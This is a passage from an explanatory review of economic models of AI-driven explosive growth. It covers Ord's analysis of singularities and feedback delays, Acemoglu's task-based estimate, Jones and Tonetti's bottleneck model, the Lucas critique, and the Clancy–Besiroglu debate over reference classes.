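Ord thinks the logarithmic form could arise if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, for example because they helped each other a little, but he admits that such cases are rare. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 restores the singularity, and duplicated work or harder ideas could easily slow growth to an exponential or less. The futurist Ray Kurzweil earlier preferred the same form, partly because he couldn't see how a finite world could contain infinite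 knowledge. That is a good reason to expect a limit, but not to prefer this equation over others that avoid infinity.

Economists have made the same choice between forms when modelling history. Roodman points out that in Ronald Lee's 1988 model, people produce ideas and ideas support more people, but growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology, so growth can accelerate without a singularity. Kremer adapted Lee's model to use the power laws common in growth theory, and his version has a singularity. The feedback between people and ideas is similar in both models, so the feedback alone doesn't determine whether a model has a singularity.

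### Feedback takes time

All these equations assume that an improvement immediately starts to produce further improvements. In practice, engineers have to build and train an AI system before it can help to design the next one. Ord calls the duration of one cycle of this feedback loop the "generation time", a term researchers already use for populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions.

He compares it with the howl of a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A continuous curve describes such short steps well enough, but it may describe AI research less well, because each step could take months or years.

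Take the earlier example of dA/dt = A², which reaches infinity at t = 1. If each loop takes one unit of time, the corresponding rule is

A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)²

Starting from 1, this gives 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. After ten loops the number has 209 digits, but it never becomes infinite, because a finite number of finite additions has a finite total. The table also includes a version in which each loop takes a tenth as long and adds a tenth of A².

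| Time | No delay | Loop takes 0.1 | Loop takes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | 6.1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | – | about 16,000 | 2 |
| 2 | – | more than 10^100 | 6 |

With the shorter delay, A is only 6 when the continuous curve becomes infinite, but it has passed 10^100 by twice that time. So a fixed delay removes the singularity and postpones the explosion, but the explosion is still large.

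The singularity can return if the loops themselves keep getting shorter. Ord proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times of infinitely many loops add up to a finite total.
- A grows beyond every limit as the number of loops increases.

He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. Suppose the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the rounds of improvement instead took 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, the total time would grow without limit, and there would be no singularity however much each round achieved.

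Two of Ord's examples show that a singularity has little to do with speed. In the first, the nth loop takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. There is no singularity, but if A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four loops, which take about two units of time. In the second, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds 1/n to A. This leads to a singularity after about 101 units, but A is only about 70 halfway there and about 230 nine-tenths of the way there, so the first example is more worrying for anyone concerned about rapid change.

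### Where the loops stop getting shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI system needs only seconds to rewrite the software that connects it to its tools, but that software is a small part of what makes AI better, so he expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if nothing else improves.

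Ord therefore finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Progress would start out exponential, at the pace of human researchers. As AI took over more of the work, the feedback loops would get shorter and growth would become superexponential. Once the loops couldn't get much shorter, growth would settle at a much faster exponential rate, and it would eventually level off as the systems approached the limits of their hardware, algorithms or training data. A hyperbola might fit the second phase well and then fail. Ord's argument makes a singularity seem less likely, but he does not estimate how short the loops could become, so it leaves open how fast growth would be in the later exponential phase.

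For the world economy, the delay makes fairly little difference. If output in the B = 0.55 economy affects growth only once a year, growth reaches 30% after about 58 years instead of 55. After about 61 years, when the continuous curve becomes infinite, the economy with yearly steps is growing by roughly 50% a year. Roodman makes the same point about delays in his own model. He thinks treating growth as continuous may be accurate enough at 1% a year but perhaps not at 1% an hour.

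Progress could be dangerously fast even if its curve kept the same shape. Ord gives the example of AI making all AI research ten times as fast. The curve would be compressed in time, so each year would bring what previously took a decade.

### The unit can change the curve

Whether growth is exponential can also depend on the unit of measurement. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. If a program gains 50 points every year, its Elo rating grows linearly, while its odds against that opponent grow exponentially, by about 33% a year.

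A singularity is harder to remove by changing units than superexponential growth, which can become slower growth if you take its logarithm. If A goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. Ord shows that the same is true of any two measures if neither can rise without limit unless the other does too.

The same improvement can make one measure infinite while another stays finite. If a system stops making mistakes altogether, the time it works before making a mistake becomes infinite, but its share of correct answers only reaches 100%. Ord applies this to the time horizon, a common measure of AI progress from the research organisation METR. The time horizon estimates how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete with a given reliability. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in METR's test, but it could still be worse than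 people at learning from few examples or at creative work.

The economic models of AI research avoid part of this problem because their unit has a definite meaning. When A stands for the efficiency of algorithms, doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so A has a natural scale and its logarithm wouldn't be a substitute. But Ord points out that such a model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He considers it a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Gross world product also has a fairly natural unit, although statisticians have to decide how to value new goods.

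A coming singularity would still be hard to detect. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. In the power-law equation, rising growth rates always lead to a singularity. But if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, as it might in a version of the robot economy with linear technology, there isn't one. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the functional form, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He still counts them as weak evidence, and suggests also watching how far and how quickly developers can shorten the loops. That would help because engineers can directly investigate whether there is a minimum generation time, whereas nobody can observe the shape of a curve at sizes the economy hasn't reached.

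### Is explosive growth a knife-edge result?

Economists call a result knife-edge if it holds only when some number has exactly the right value. Samuel Hammond argues in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that the forecasts by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu depend on such conditions. He starts from the formula Y = A × K^α, where A is again technology and K includes AI workers as well as ordinary machines. If α is slightly below 1 and technology stays fixed, growth eventually fades. If α is exactly 1, growth is steady, and if it is slightly above 1, output goes to infinity. Hammond says that once AI removes human labour from the formula, explosive growth is "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics".

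He is right that the conclusion follows easily from the assumptions. But "knife-edge" describes steady growth better than explosive growth. If one accepts the estimate of 0.32 for the returns to research, growth in the models with research accelerates for any α above 0.68, and only one exact value of α gives steady growth.

A more serious version of Hammond's charge is that nobody knows the returns to research well enough. He expects the figure of 0.32 to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. If it reached zero, an explosion would require α to exceed 1, which a fixed input such as land would normally prevent. But he does not estimate how fast the returns would fall, and AI that could do all research might be such a breakthrough.

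Hammond also argues that increasing returns in one part of the economy may not add up to increasing returns for the whole. He imagines a pizzeria that invests its revenue in better ways of making pizza, so that the more it sells, the more productive it becomes. Eventually people get tired of pizza and buy hamburgers instead. The pizzeria's discoveries don't necessarily help anyone make hamburgers, so hamburger makers have to improve their productivity separately. Similarly, New York may become more productive as talented people move there, but the places they leave become less so. Some newer growth theories include this effect. In them, a larger economy has more kinds of product and its researchers spread out over all of them, so growth doesn't speed up.

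This is a good objection to adding up success stories from individual industries, but it is weaker against the models, for two reasons. First, semi-endogenous models already assume that a larger research workforce doesn't permanently raise the growth rate, and they still predict accelerating growth once output can buy researchers. Second, an economy that builds a second pizzeria and a second hamburger restaurant, each with its own machines and AI staff, doubles its output of both without any new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu's version without technological progress relies only on this kind of copying and can still produce growth above 30%. Hammond's argument therefore counts against acceleration more than against fast growth, unless people stop wanting more of everything, which he also thinks possible. He quotes the economist Charles Jones as saying that there has been remarkably little work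 on measuring how strong the increasing returns from ideas are, and the lack of measurements is a problem for both sides.

### Steady growth needs explaining too

Roodman objects that Solow built constant growth into his model, and constant growth is a knife-edge case too. In Roodman's illustrative economy, where fixed natural resources have a share of one tenth and every other input responds to output, steady growth would require each doubling of technology to cut what a given research budget adds to technology by a factor of exactly 512. With a smaller factor, growth tends to accelerate once the economy has escaped poverty. Roodman reworks the American data behind *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* and estimates the factor at about 8.

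Semi-endogenous models avoid this knife edge, but their steady economic growth depends on steady population growth, which they assume rather than explain. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per head stayed steady. This may be partly because the number of researchers grew faster than the population, which couldn't continue forever.

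But the leading economies did grow steadily for two centuries, and a model in which that is a coincidence probably lacks something that stabilises growth. Hammond adopts Philippon's straight line for productivity and expects AI to make it steeper, so that growth speeds up, perhaps dramatically, and then fades. He struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. His forecast depends on a functional form as much as the forecasts he criticises do, although the modern data support his choice better than they support an exponential.

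Knife edges also matter less over a limited range, and most defenders claim only that their models hold over such a range, since hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Suppose AI lets the stock of machines start growing by 30% a year, with technology fixed and a constant share of output invested. If α is 0.95, growth keeps slowing forever, while if α is 1.05, it speeds up and reaches a singularity after about 67 years. But by the time the stock has grown a thousandfold, which takes between 19 and 28 years, it is growing by about 21% a year in the first case and 42% in the second.

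## Why do simple models of AI give such different answers?

A model of a few equations can also predict that AI will barely affect growth. The best-known example is *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, by the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025). MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports his estimate that AI will raise US GDP by 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years. An economy growing by 30% a year would be almost 14 times as large after ten years.

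### Multiplying tasks by savings

Acemoglu treats production as a long list of tasks and relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. According to this theorem, when something becomes slightly cheaper to produce, the economy gains in proportion to how much of its output depends on that thing. If transport accounts for 10% of GDP and becomes 5% cheaper, for instance, TFP rises by about 0.5%. For AI, the calculation is

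gain in TFP = share of GDP from affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the share of tasks affected to two earlier studies. One estimated that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, and the other that about 23% of exposed tasks would be worth automating, which together give 4.6% of tasks. MIT puts the resulting gain in total factor productivity (TFP) at roughly 0.05% a year, or about 0.5% over the decade. That implies that AI cuts the cost of each affected task by slightly more than a tenth on average. GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity also leads firms to invest more.

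The result depends heavily on the inputs. If all the exposed tasks were worth automating, the gain would be above 2% with the same saving per task, and 10% if AI halved the cost of those tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth. That is more than ten times Acemoglu's figure.

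The formula based on Hulten's theorem cannot produce explosive growth, whatever inputs are chosen. Even if AI cut the cost of every task to zero, the formula would give a gain of 100%, or about 7% a year over ten years. This limit comes from the formula rather than from anything about AI. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, and the formula has no feedback by which higher output could fund more machines or research.

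### What the calculation leaves out

Acemoglu's formula counts only savings on tasks that people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that his paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels. If AI helped researchers discover a new class of materials, or let firms sell something nobody could make before, the formula would miss the gains.

This is a good reason not to read half a percent as an upper limit on what AI can do. It is a weaker objection to the estimate as a ten-year forecast, because inventions usually take a long time to affect the whole economy. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of tasks that hold back production. In a talk with the same title, Jones pointed out that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change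 the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held races for them.

The two kinds of model also describe different periods. Acemoglu's estimates of what AI can do come from studies published in 2023 and 2024, and he applies them to one decade. Models with full automation describe what happens once machines can do nearly all human work, whenever that may be. AI could therefore add half a percent to productivity by the mid-2030s and still cause explosive growth in 2060.

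The share of tasks that machines can do matters most among these differences. The version of Erdil and Besiroglu's model without technological progress also leaves out better research, but growth in it can still exceed 30% a year because machines can replace all workers. It is harder to predict what happens when machines can do only some tasks, such as half or 90% of them.

### How scarce tasks limit output

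A model's answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 1, people spend a constant share of their income on each task, however cheap it becomes. Below 1, a task that becomes cheaper takes up a smaller share of spending, and a larger share goes to tasks that are still scarce.

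Suppose all tasks are equally important and each starts with an output of 1. Total output is then

Y = (average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of one task. If σ is 0.5, this simplifies to 1/Y = the average of 1/Yᵢ. The average speed of a journey follows the same rule. On a trip with ten equal stretches, making nine of them instantaneous cuts the travel time to a tenth, so the trip becomes ten times as fast and no faster. In the same way, if 90% of tasks become unlimited, output rises tenfold. If σ is 1, output rises without limit as soon as any share of tasks becomes unlimited.

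More generally, if a share s of tasks becomes unlimited and σ is below 1, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies this formula, which Jones and Tonetti derive, to several shares and elasticities.

| Share of tasks that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 | no limit |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 2.6 | no limit |
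| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 5 | no limit |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 215 | no limit |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 46,000 | no limit |

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so even unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti also consider all the work that people could do remotely with a computer, which they assume is half of all labour, or about a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, an unlimited supply of this work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a 19% gain from replacing all cognitive labour, assuming that such labour makes up half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives that figure if σ is 0.2.

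These gains are small partly because the calculation assumes that the office workers whose jobs AI has taken over produce nothing. If they all moved to the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those jobs would double, and a rough calculation with the same formula raises the gain from 19% to about 48%. The effect is larger when machines take over more tasks. If machines can do unlimited amounts of 90% of tasks and σ is 0.5, moving every worker to the remaining 10% puts ten times as many people on each of those tasks, and output rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu got the hundredfold increase in their example this way, with the same share of tasks. Retraining everyone would take time, so the smaller gains are more realistic for the first years and the larger ones for the long run.

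### From bottlenecks to growth rates

A bottleneck is a scarce task that limits output. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, builds bottlenecks into a growth model. In Jones and Tonetti's summary of the model, machines take over more tasks at a rate set outside it. Each remaining human task then gets more labour, while the existing machines are spread over more tasks. If tasks substitute poorly for each other, the automated ones become plentiful and cheap, and most spending goes to the work that people still do. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Growth then depends on how fast the remaining human work improves or is automated. Explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

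Jones and Tonetti, who call bottlenecks "weak links", tried to measure how this has worked in the United States. In their model, a firm automates a task as soon as machines can do it as cheaply as workers, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards because machines improve faster than people, by an estimated three percentage points or more a year. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had improved just as fast, private-sector TFP growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower.

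In the simulations of the future, automation speeds up research, which improves machines and so leads to more automation. In one set of numbers, machines keep improving at the pace typical of the private sector. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved much faster. Each set is combined with three possibilities for the last few tasks.

| | AI continues the past | Whole economy like computers |
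|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per head at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | growth explodes, but not in the next 75 years | income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | growth slowly approaches 19% | income becomes infinite before 2060 |
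| If people always do 3% of tasks | growth eventually falls to 0.5% | growth eventually falls to 0.5% |

With the first set of numbers, income per head in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. The second set describes an imaginary economy, since it starts in 2020 with twice the actual growth rate. Even there, bottlenecks mean that the full model takes about 40 years to go to infinity, compared with 23 for the one-variable hyperbola with the same returns and starting growth.

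Jones and Tonetti describe their results as preliminary, and the numbers have changed between drafts. In January 2026, they put the gain by 2060 at 19% instead of 13%. In his talk in May, Jones showed growth of 13% for 2040 in the computer-like economy, up from just under 10% in March. The slow start remained through these revisions, so it is the more reliable part of the result.

The long-run prediction is much less stable. When the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, long-run growth of income per head is

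Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures the overall strength of the feedback. With n at 1%, growth is 9% if Φ is 0.90, 19% if it is 0.95 and 49% if it is 0.98. At 1 or above, growth explodes. The March draft has a Φ of 0.95, while the January draft had a value above 1.

Φ in turn depends on how fast machines have taken over tasks, which no official statistics record. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. Its answers implied that 33% of private-sector tasks were automated in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Under Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, growth would explode if that rate reached 1.75%. If ChatGPT had put the 2023 share at 82%, the rate would have been 1.8%. A difference that small would hardly affect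 growth over the next few decades, but it determines whether the model predicts a limit in the long run.

### Replies to the bottleneck objection

Defenders of explosive growth reply that a bottleneck limits how large the economy can get, but that the limit may be very high. An economy that could grow tenfold before reaching its limit could grow by 30% a year for almost nine years. Erdil and Besiroglu's complaint that objectors rarely quantify their limits was also fair for bottlenecks in 2023. Jones and Tonetti have since supplied numbers, and at their σ of 0.3 the limit can be low. If 90% of tasks became unlimited and workers stayed in their current tasks, output would rise 2.7-fold, enough for less than four years of growth at 30%. If workers moved to the remaining 10% of tasks, output would rise about 27-fold, enough for twelve and a half years.

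Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that the objection often requires a lower elasticity than economists usually report for capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite three sources for that elasticity: a review of many studies with an average of 0.3, a study by Alwyn Young with values of 0.4 to 0.5, and one by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval with values of 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ should be lower than these estimates. When wages rise, firms can spend more on tasks that machines already do, or they can buy machines for tasks that workers used to do. The estimates include both responses, while σ covers only the first. This is a convincing answer to Erdil and Besiroglu's point, at least for an economy that still needs people for some tasks.

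Full automation would remove bottlenecks of this kind, because no human tasks would be left to limit output. Davidson's argument largely assumes they are gone, since it starts from machines that can replace people in nearly all work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes the same reply to Jones and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The blogger agrees that bottlenecks cause most of the slowness in Jones's simulations, but thinks robots will be able to do general human work by about 2030. He cites the rising length of the computer tasks that AI can complete, and claims that the pattern will extend to physical work.

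Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. His reply is logically sound, but the disagreement is then about when capable robots will arrive, and trends in computer tasks are only indirect evidence about that. People may also keep some tasks, such as professional sport, because customers want a person to do them. Even if growth no longer depended on human work, other bottlenecks could remain. The blogger expects energy to be one, and Conversable Economist mentions land and natural resources.

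*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces the divide mainly to bottlenecks. But Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He and the optimists agree that growth could explode once machines do everything, but disagree about how long it will take to automate the last tasks.

### What is known about the elasticity

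Some evidence for a low σ comes from computers. The number of transistors on a chip has risen about 50-million-fold since the 1970s. Yet the share of US private-sector income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. If the elasticity σ is below 1, this share should fall as computers get cheaper, because prices fall faster than use grows. A low σ also helps explain why US income per head kept growing by about 2% a year while computing power became so cheap. But computers are only one kind of machine, and their share could rise again if they could do many new kinds of work, even if σ stayed the same.

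Estimates for capital and labour have a different weakness. They describe how firms responded to ordinary changes in wages and machine prices. The formula above applies the elasticity to a world in which most tasks are unlimited, and nobody has observed anything close to that. Estimates of 0.3 and 0.7 both come from respectable studies. If 90% of tasks became unlimited, the first would imply a 2.7-fold rise in output and the second a 215-fold rise. If σ is lower than these estimates, as Jones and Tonetti argue, the rise would be smaller.

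The tasks that machines have never done may also differ from those they have already taken over. They could be harder to do without, since there may be no good replacement for a nurse at a patient's bedside. Or firms could avoid them. If robots couldn't iron shirts, for example, manufacturers could switch to fabrics that don't need ironing. Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks and allows only for new ways of doing each one, so it covers such a change only if the new fabric counts as a new way to produce an uncreased shirt.

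Past data provide even less information about the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti fitted all three of their long-run possibilities to the same US data since 1950, and they note that these data don't determine what happens in the long run. With their private-sector numbers, the three paths also stay almost identical for the next 75 years. Whether growth then falls to 0.5% or explodes depends on whether we assume that people will always have to do 3% of the work.

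## Can past growth guide forecasts about a technology without precedent?

Jones and Tonetti's three futures fit the same past equally well and differ only in what happens once machines do almost everything. Some critics draw a general lesson from cases like this and reject any forecast about such an economy that rests on past growth. Their argument has three steps:

1. A relation fitted to data is reliable only while whatever produced the data keeps working in the same way.
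2. Transformative technology would change how the economy works.
3. So a good fit to past growth cannot support any forecast about an economy with that technology.

The 1960 forecast of infinite population failed in this way, because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. But what we know about the past can still be useful. An engineer can often work out how a bridge will behave under a heavier load than it has ever carried, because the strength of steel doesn't depend on the traffic. A forecast about AI can likewise use past data if it relies on things that AI would leave unchanged, though it is hard to know which things those are.

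### A relation that broke when governments relied on it

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who described it in 1976. His example was the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. It seemed to mean that governments could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation.

Suppose that the economy really works like this:

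unemployment = 6% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If unions and employers expect inflation of 2%, they agree on wages with that figure in mind. When inflation turns out to be 4%, wages are worth less than planned, so employers hire more people and unemployment falls from 6% to 5%. A statistician with data from such years would find that two extra points of inflation reduce unemployment by one point. But if the central bank relies on this finding and keeps inflation at 4%, workers come to expect 4% and ask for higher wages. Unemployment then returns to 6%, while inflation stays at 4%.

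The statistician fitted the data correctly, but the fitted relation depended on expectations, which the new policy changed. The full equation still holds. Lucas therefore wanted economists to build their models on things that a policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Relying on technology to stay the same is awkward for forecasts about AI, because AI would change it.

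### Moore's law with faster engineers

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used the Lucas critique against people who extrapolate from the history of economics and technology. His main example is Moore's law, the trend of transistor counts on a chip doubling about every 18 months. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart that continued this trend past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that intelligent machines would keep the trend going.

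Yudkowsky objects that Moore's law describes what human engineers achieved at human speed. Minds that ran a million times as fast could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be strange if they still needed 18 months to design the next generation of chips. If engineers sped up along with their computers, each doubling would take half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's example, and computing power would become infinite after three years. Yudkowsky doesn't trust that calculation as a forecast, and concludes only that progress would be much faster than the old trend.

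Someone can distrust extrapolation without being sceptical about AI. Hanson's forecasts already have world output doubling within a year, and Yudkowsky thinks they are too low because they count extra workers but leave out minds that are faster, larger or better designed. The Lucas critique is only a reason to think an old trend may break. Predicting the direction takes a separate argument, and Yudkowsky's argument about the speed of thought is little help in estimating how long it takes to build a chip factory. He also concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and can easily go wrong.

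### Which parts of a growth model would survive?

The Lucas critique is most damaging to Roodman's one-variable equation, which relates growth to output without explaining why they are connected. The models with several inputs are closer to what Lucas asked for, because they use the link from output to population to explain both the long acceleration and its end. Predicting the effects of AI with these models means changing only that link.

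Erdil and Besiroglu credit the semi-endogenous model with correctly predicting the acceleration of growth, the end of that acceleration, and the peak rate of long-run economic growth. The model implies that this peak should be roughly the highest rate at which populations grow, a few percent a year, and it has been. If one mechanism explains growth in both farming and industrial societies, that is some reason to think it would still apply after another large change.

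The numbers in the model are less likely to remain accurate. Economists estimated the returns to research from human researchers, and the elasticity of substitution from machines that could do only some kinds of work. AI might change both. The argument that a second identical factory doubles production depends much less on such measurements. So the claim that growth would speed up if machines replaced all labour is better supported than any claim about how fast it would become.

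This limit is one reason Erdil and Besiroglu avoid high confidence. In the first version of their paper, they gave even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth would both happen. In a later version, they made the weaker claim that the odds of explosive growth are even if AI can do nearly all tasks. But they added that a conditional probability below 20% would be unreasonably low.

### Which past cases are similar?

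The usual defence of extrapolation comes from psychology. Daniel Kahneman, working with Amos Tversky and later with Dan Lovallo, distinguished an inside view of a project, based on its details, from an outside view, based on how similar projects turned out. People usually expect to finish their Christmas shopping earlier than they do, and imagining the details makes them more optimistic. Their estimates improve if they consider when they finished last year. Planners who know their own project in detail often make worse forecasts than outsiders who know only how long such projects take.

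Roodman's forecast is an outside view in this sense, since it uses twelve thousand years of output data and no information about AI. Hanson defends the approach more directly in blog posts that Yudkowsky quotes. He warns that errors build up quickly when people reason about details, and that they nearly always find a reason why the present case is an exception, as they did during the dotcom boom. New theories are easy to invent, so he wants them to prove useful on familiar problems before anyone applies them to the distant future.

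To take an outside view, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, a set of similar past cases. This is easy for Christmas shopping, but people have proposed very different reference classes for AI.

| Reference class | Who uses it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry | Hanson | A new growth mode, with output doubling every week to month |
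| World output since 10,000 BCE | Roodman | Growth that keeps accelerating |
| Progress in computing | Kurzweil | Computers that keep improving at their usual pace |
| Electricity, chemistry and computers | Clancy | Growth that stays near 2% |
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | A commenter whom Yudkowsky cites | Nothing, since all such beliefs have been wrong |

Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works when a new case resembles past cases about as much as they resemble each other, as with this year's Christmas shopping and last year's. When everyone names a different "obvious" reference class, he takes this as a sign that the new case is too different. This is a good test, and AI fails it because people disagree about which reference class it belongs to. But economists also disagree about which causal model to use, and their models' predictions range from a 1% gain in ten years to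 infinite output. Yudkowsky replies that people can at least check a proposed cause against evidence, whereas he doesn't know what to do when two people prefer different reference classes.

However, forecasters can use evidence about causes to choose between reference classes. For example, the choice between early farming societies and electricity depends on whether AI would make the supply of workers grow with output, as farming did but electricity didn't.

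### Electricity, chemistry and computers

The economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's co-author, argued over this comparison in *The Great Inflection?* (2023). They debated whether AI that can do most or all human work would make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as in the last century, for at least a decade. If income per head grew by 20% a year instead of 2%, ten years would produce roughly as much growth as 90 years do now. Besiroglu put the chance of such an acceleration at 65%, and Clancy at 10% to 20%.

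Clancy pointed out that electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed daily life without visibly changing the rate of economic growth. Income per head in the United States kept rising by about 2% a year throughout. Besiroglu answered that none of these technologies replaced human labour in general. They made workers more productive, but the number of workers still depended on how many children people had. AI would let companies increase the workforce by investing in computers.

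Clancy wasn't convinced that this made AI so different, because machines have been taking over human work for a long time. He described a simple model in which inventors have to complete many tasks and can't skip any. Each task takes 1% more hours every year, because innovation gets harder. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people who used to do them can move to the remaining tasks, which then have about 1% more workers. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. In this model, automation can go on for a century without speeding up growth. Growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or covers every task.

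Besiroglu largely agreed with that condition but expected AI to meet it. Past machines each automated a small part of production, and firms had to reorganise at great expense to use them. An AI system able to do whatever a person can would take over many tasks at once. Developers can also buy more computing power more easily than earlier inventors could buy more ingenuity. Based on trends at the time, he expected developers to have enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks within a few decades of having enough for the first 20%.

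Clancy replied that the computing power used to train AI had already grown enormously in ten years without affecting economic growth. Besiroglu had said that computing power grew 100-million-fold, although his six-month doubling time implies only a millionfold. With either figure, the lack of an effect is weak evidence against Besiroglu's theory. The theory predicts faster growth only when AI does a large share of the economy's work, and in 2023 AI did very little of it.

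Clancy expected many small obstacles to slow the automation. Robots might have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice. Crops take time to grow, patients take time to respond to drugs, and many professions require a licence. He thought people could overcome any one of these obstacles, but that together they would keep growth below the explosive range. Besiroglu suggested ways around them. For example, engineers could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of launching one, watching it fail and launching a new design a year later. Clancy fairly called such answers speculative, but his prediction about the obstacles' combined effect is speculative too.

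The steady growth of the last century is therefore better evidence about technologies that replace some labour than about one that replaces nearly all of it. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same distinction. They would not expect cheap nuclear fusion to cause explosive growth, and they agree that a typical new technology has only a small chance of doing so.

The number of past cases is also small, and it depends on which technologies we count. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After three technologies that didn't accelerate growth, the rule gives the next one a 1 in 5 chance of doing so. If we also count cars and aeroplanes, the chance is 1 in 7, and with a list of fifty inventions it is about 2%.

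Clancy also objected to the models themselves. Economists try to choose simplifications that don't affect the answer, but one that is harmless at 2% growth may not be at 20%. He trusts the models when they predict faster growth, but not their estimates of how much faster. He also argues that if intelligence were powerful enough to forecast a world transformed by new technology, machines with far more of it could probably transform the world. If reasoning can't produce such forecasts, AI may achieve less than people expect. One weakness of this argument is that inventors can run experiments and learn from their failures, which people forecasting the economy of 2080 can't do.

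### What the reviewers of Davidson's report thought

Two of the economists who reviewed Davidson's report were much more sceptical than he was. Benjamin Jones, who helped to write the 2019 chapter on bottlenecks, thought that growth of 30% a year was very unlikely. He objected to the argument that growth could rise tenfold again, as it did from 0.3% to 3%. The multiple depends on the starting rate. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was once zero, the multiple is infinite. Jones thinks the safer conclusion is that growth has risen by about three percentage points. Another rise of that size would bring growth to about 6%, rather than the 30% that Davidson's measure would suggest.

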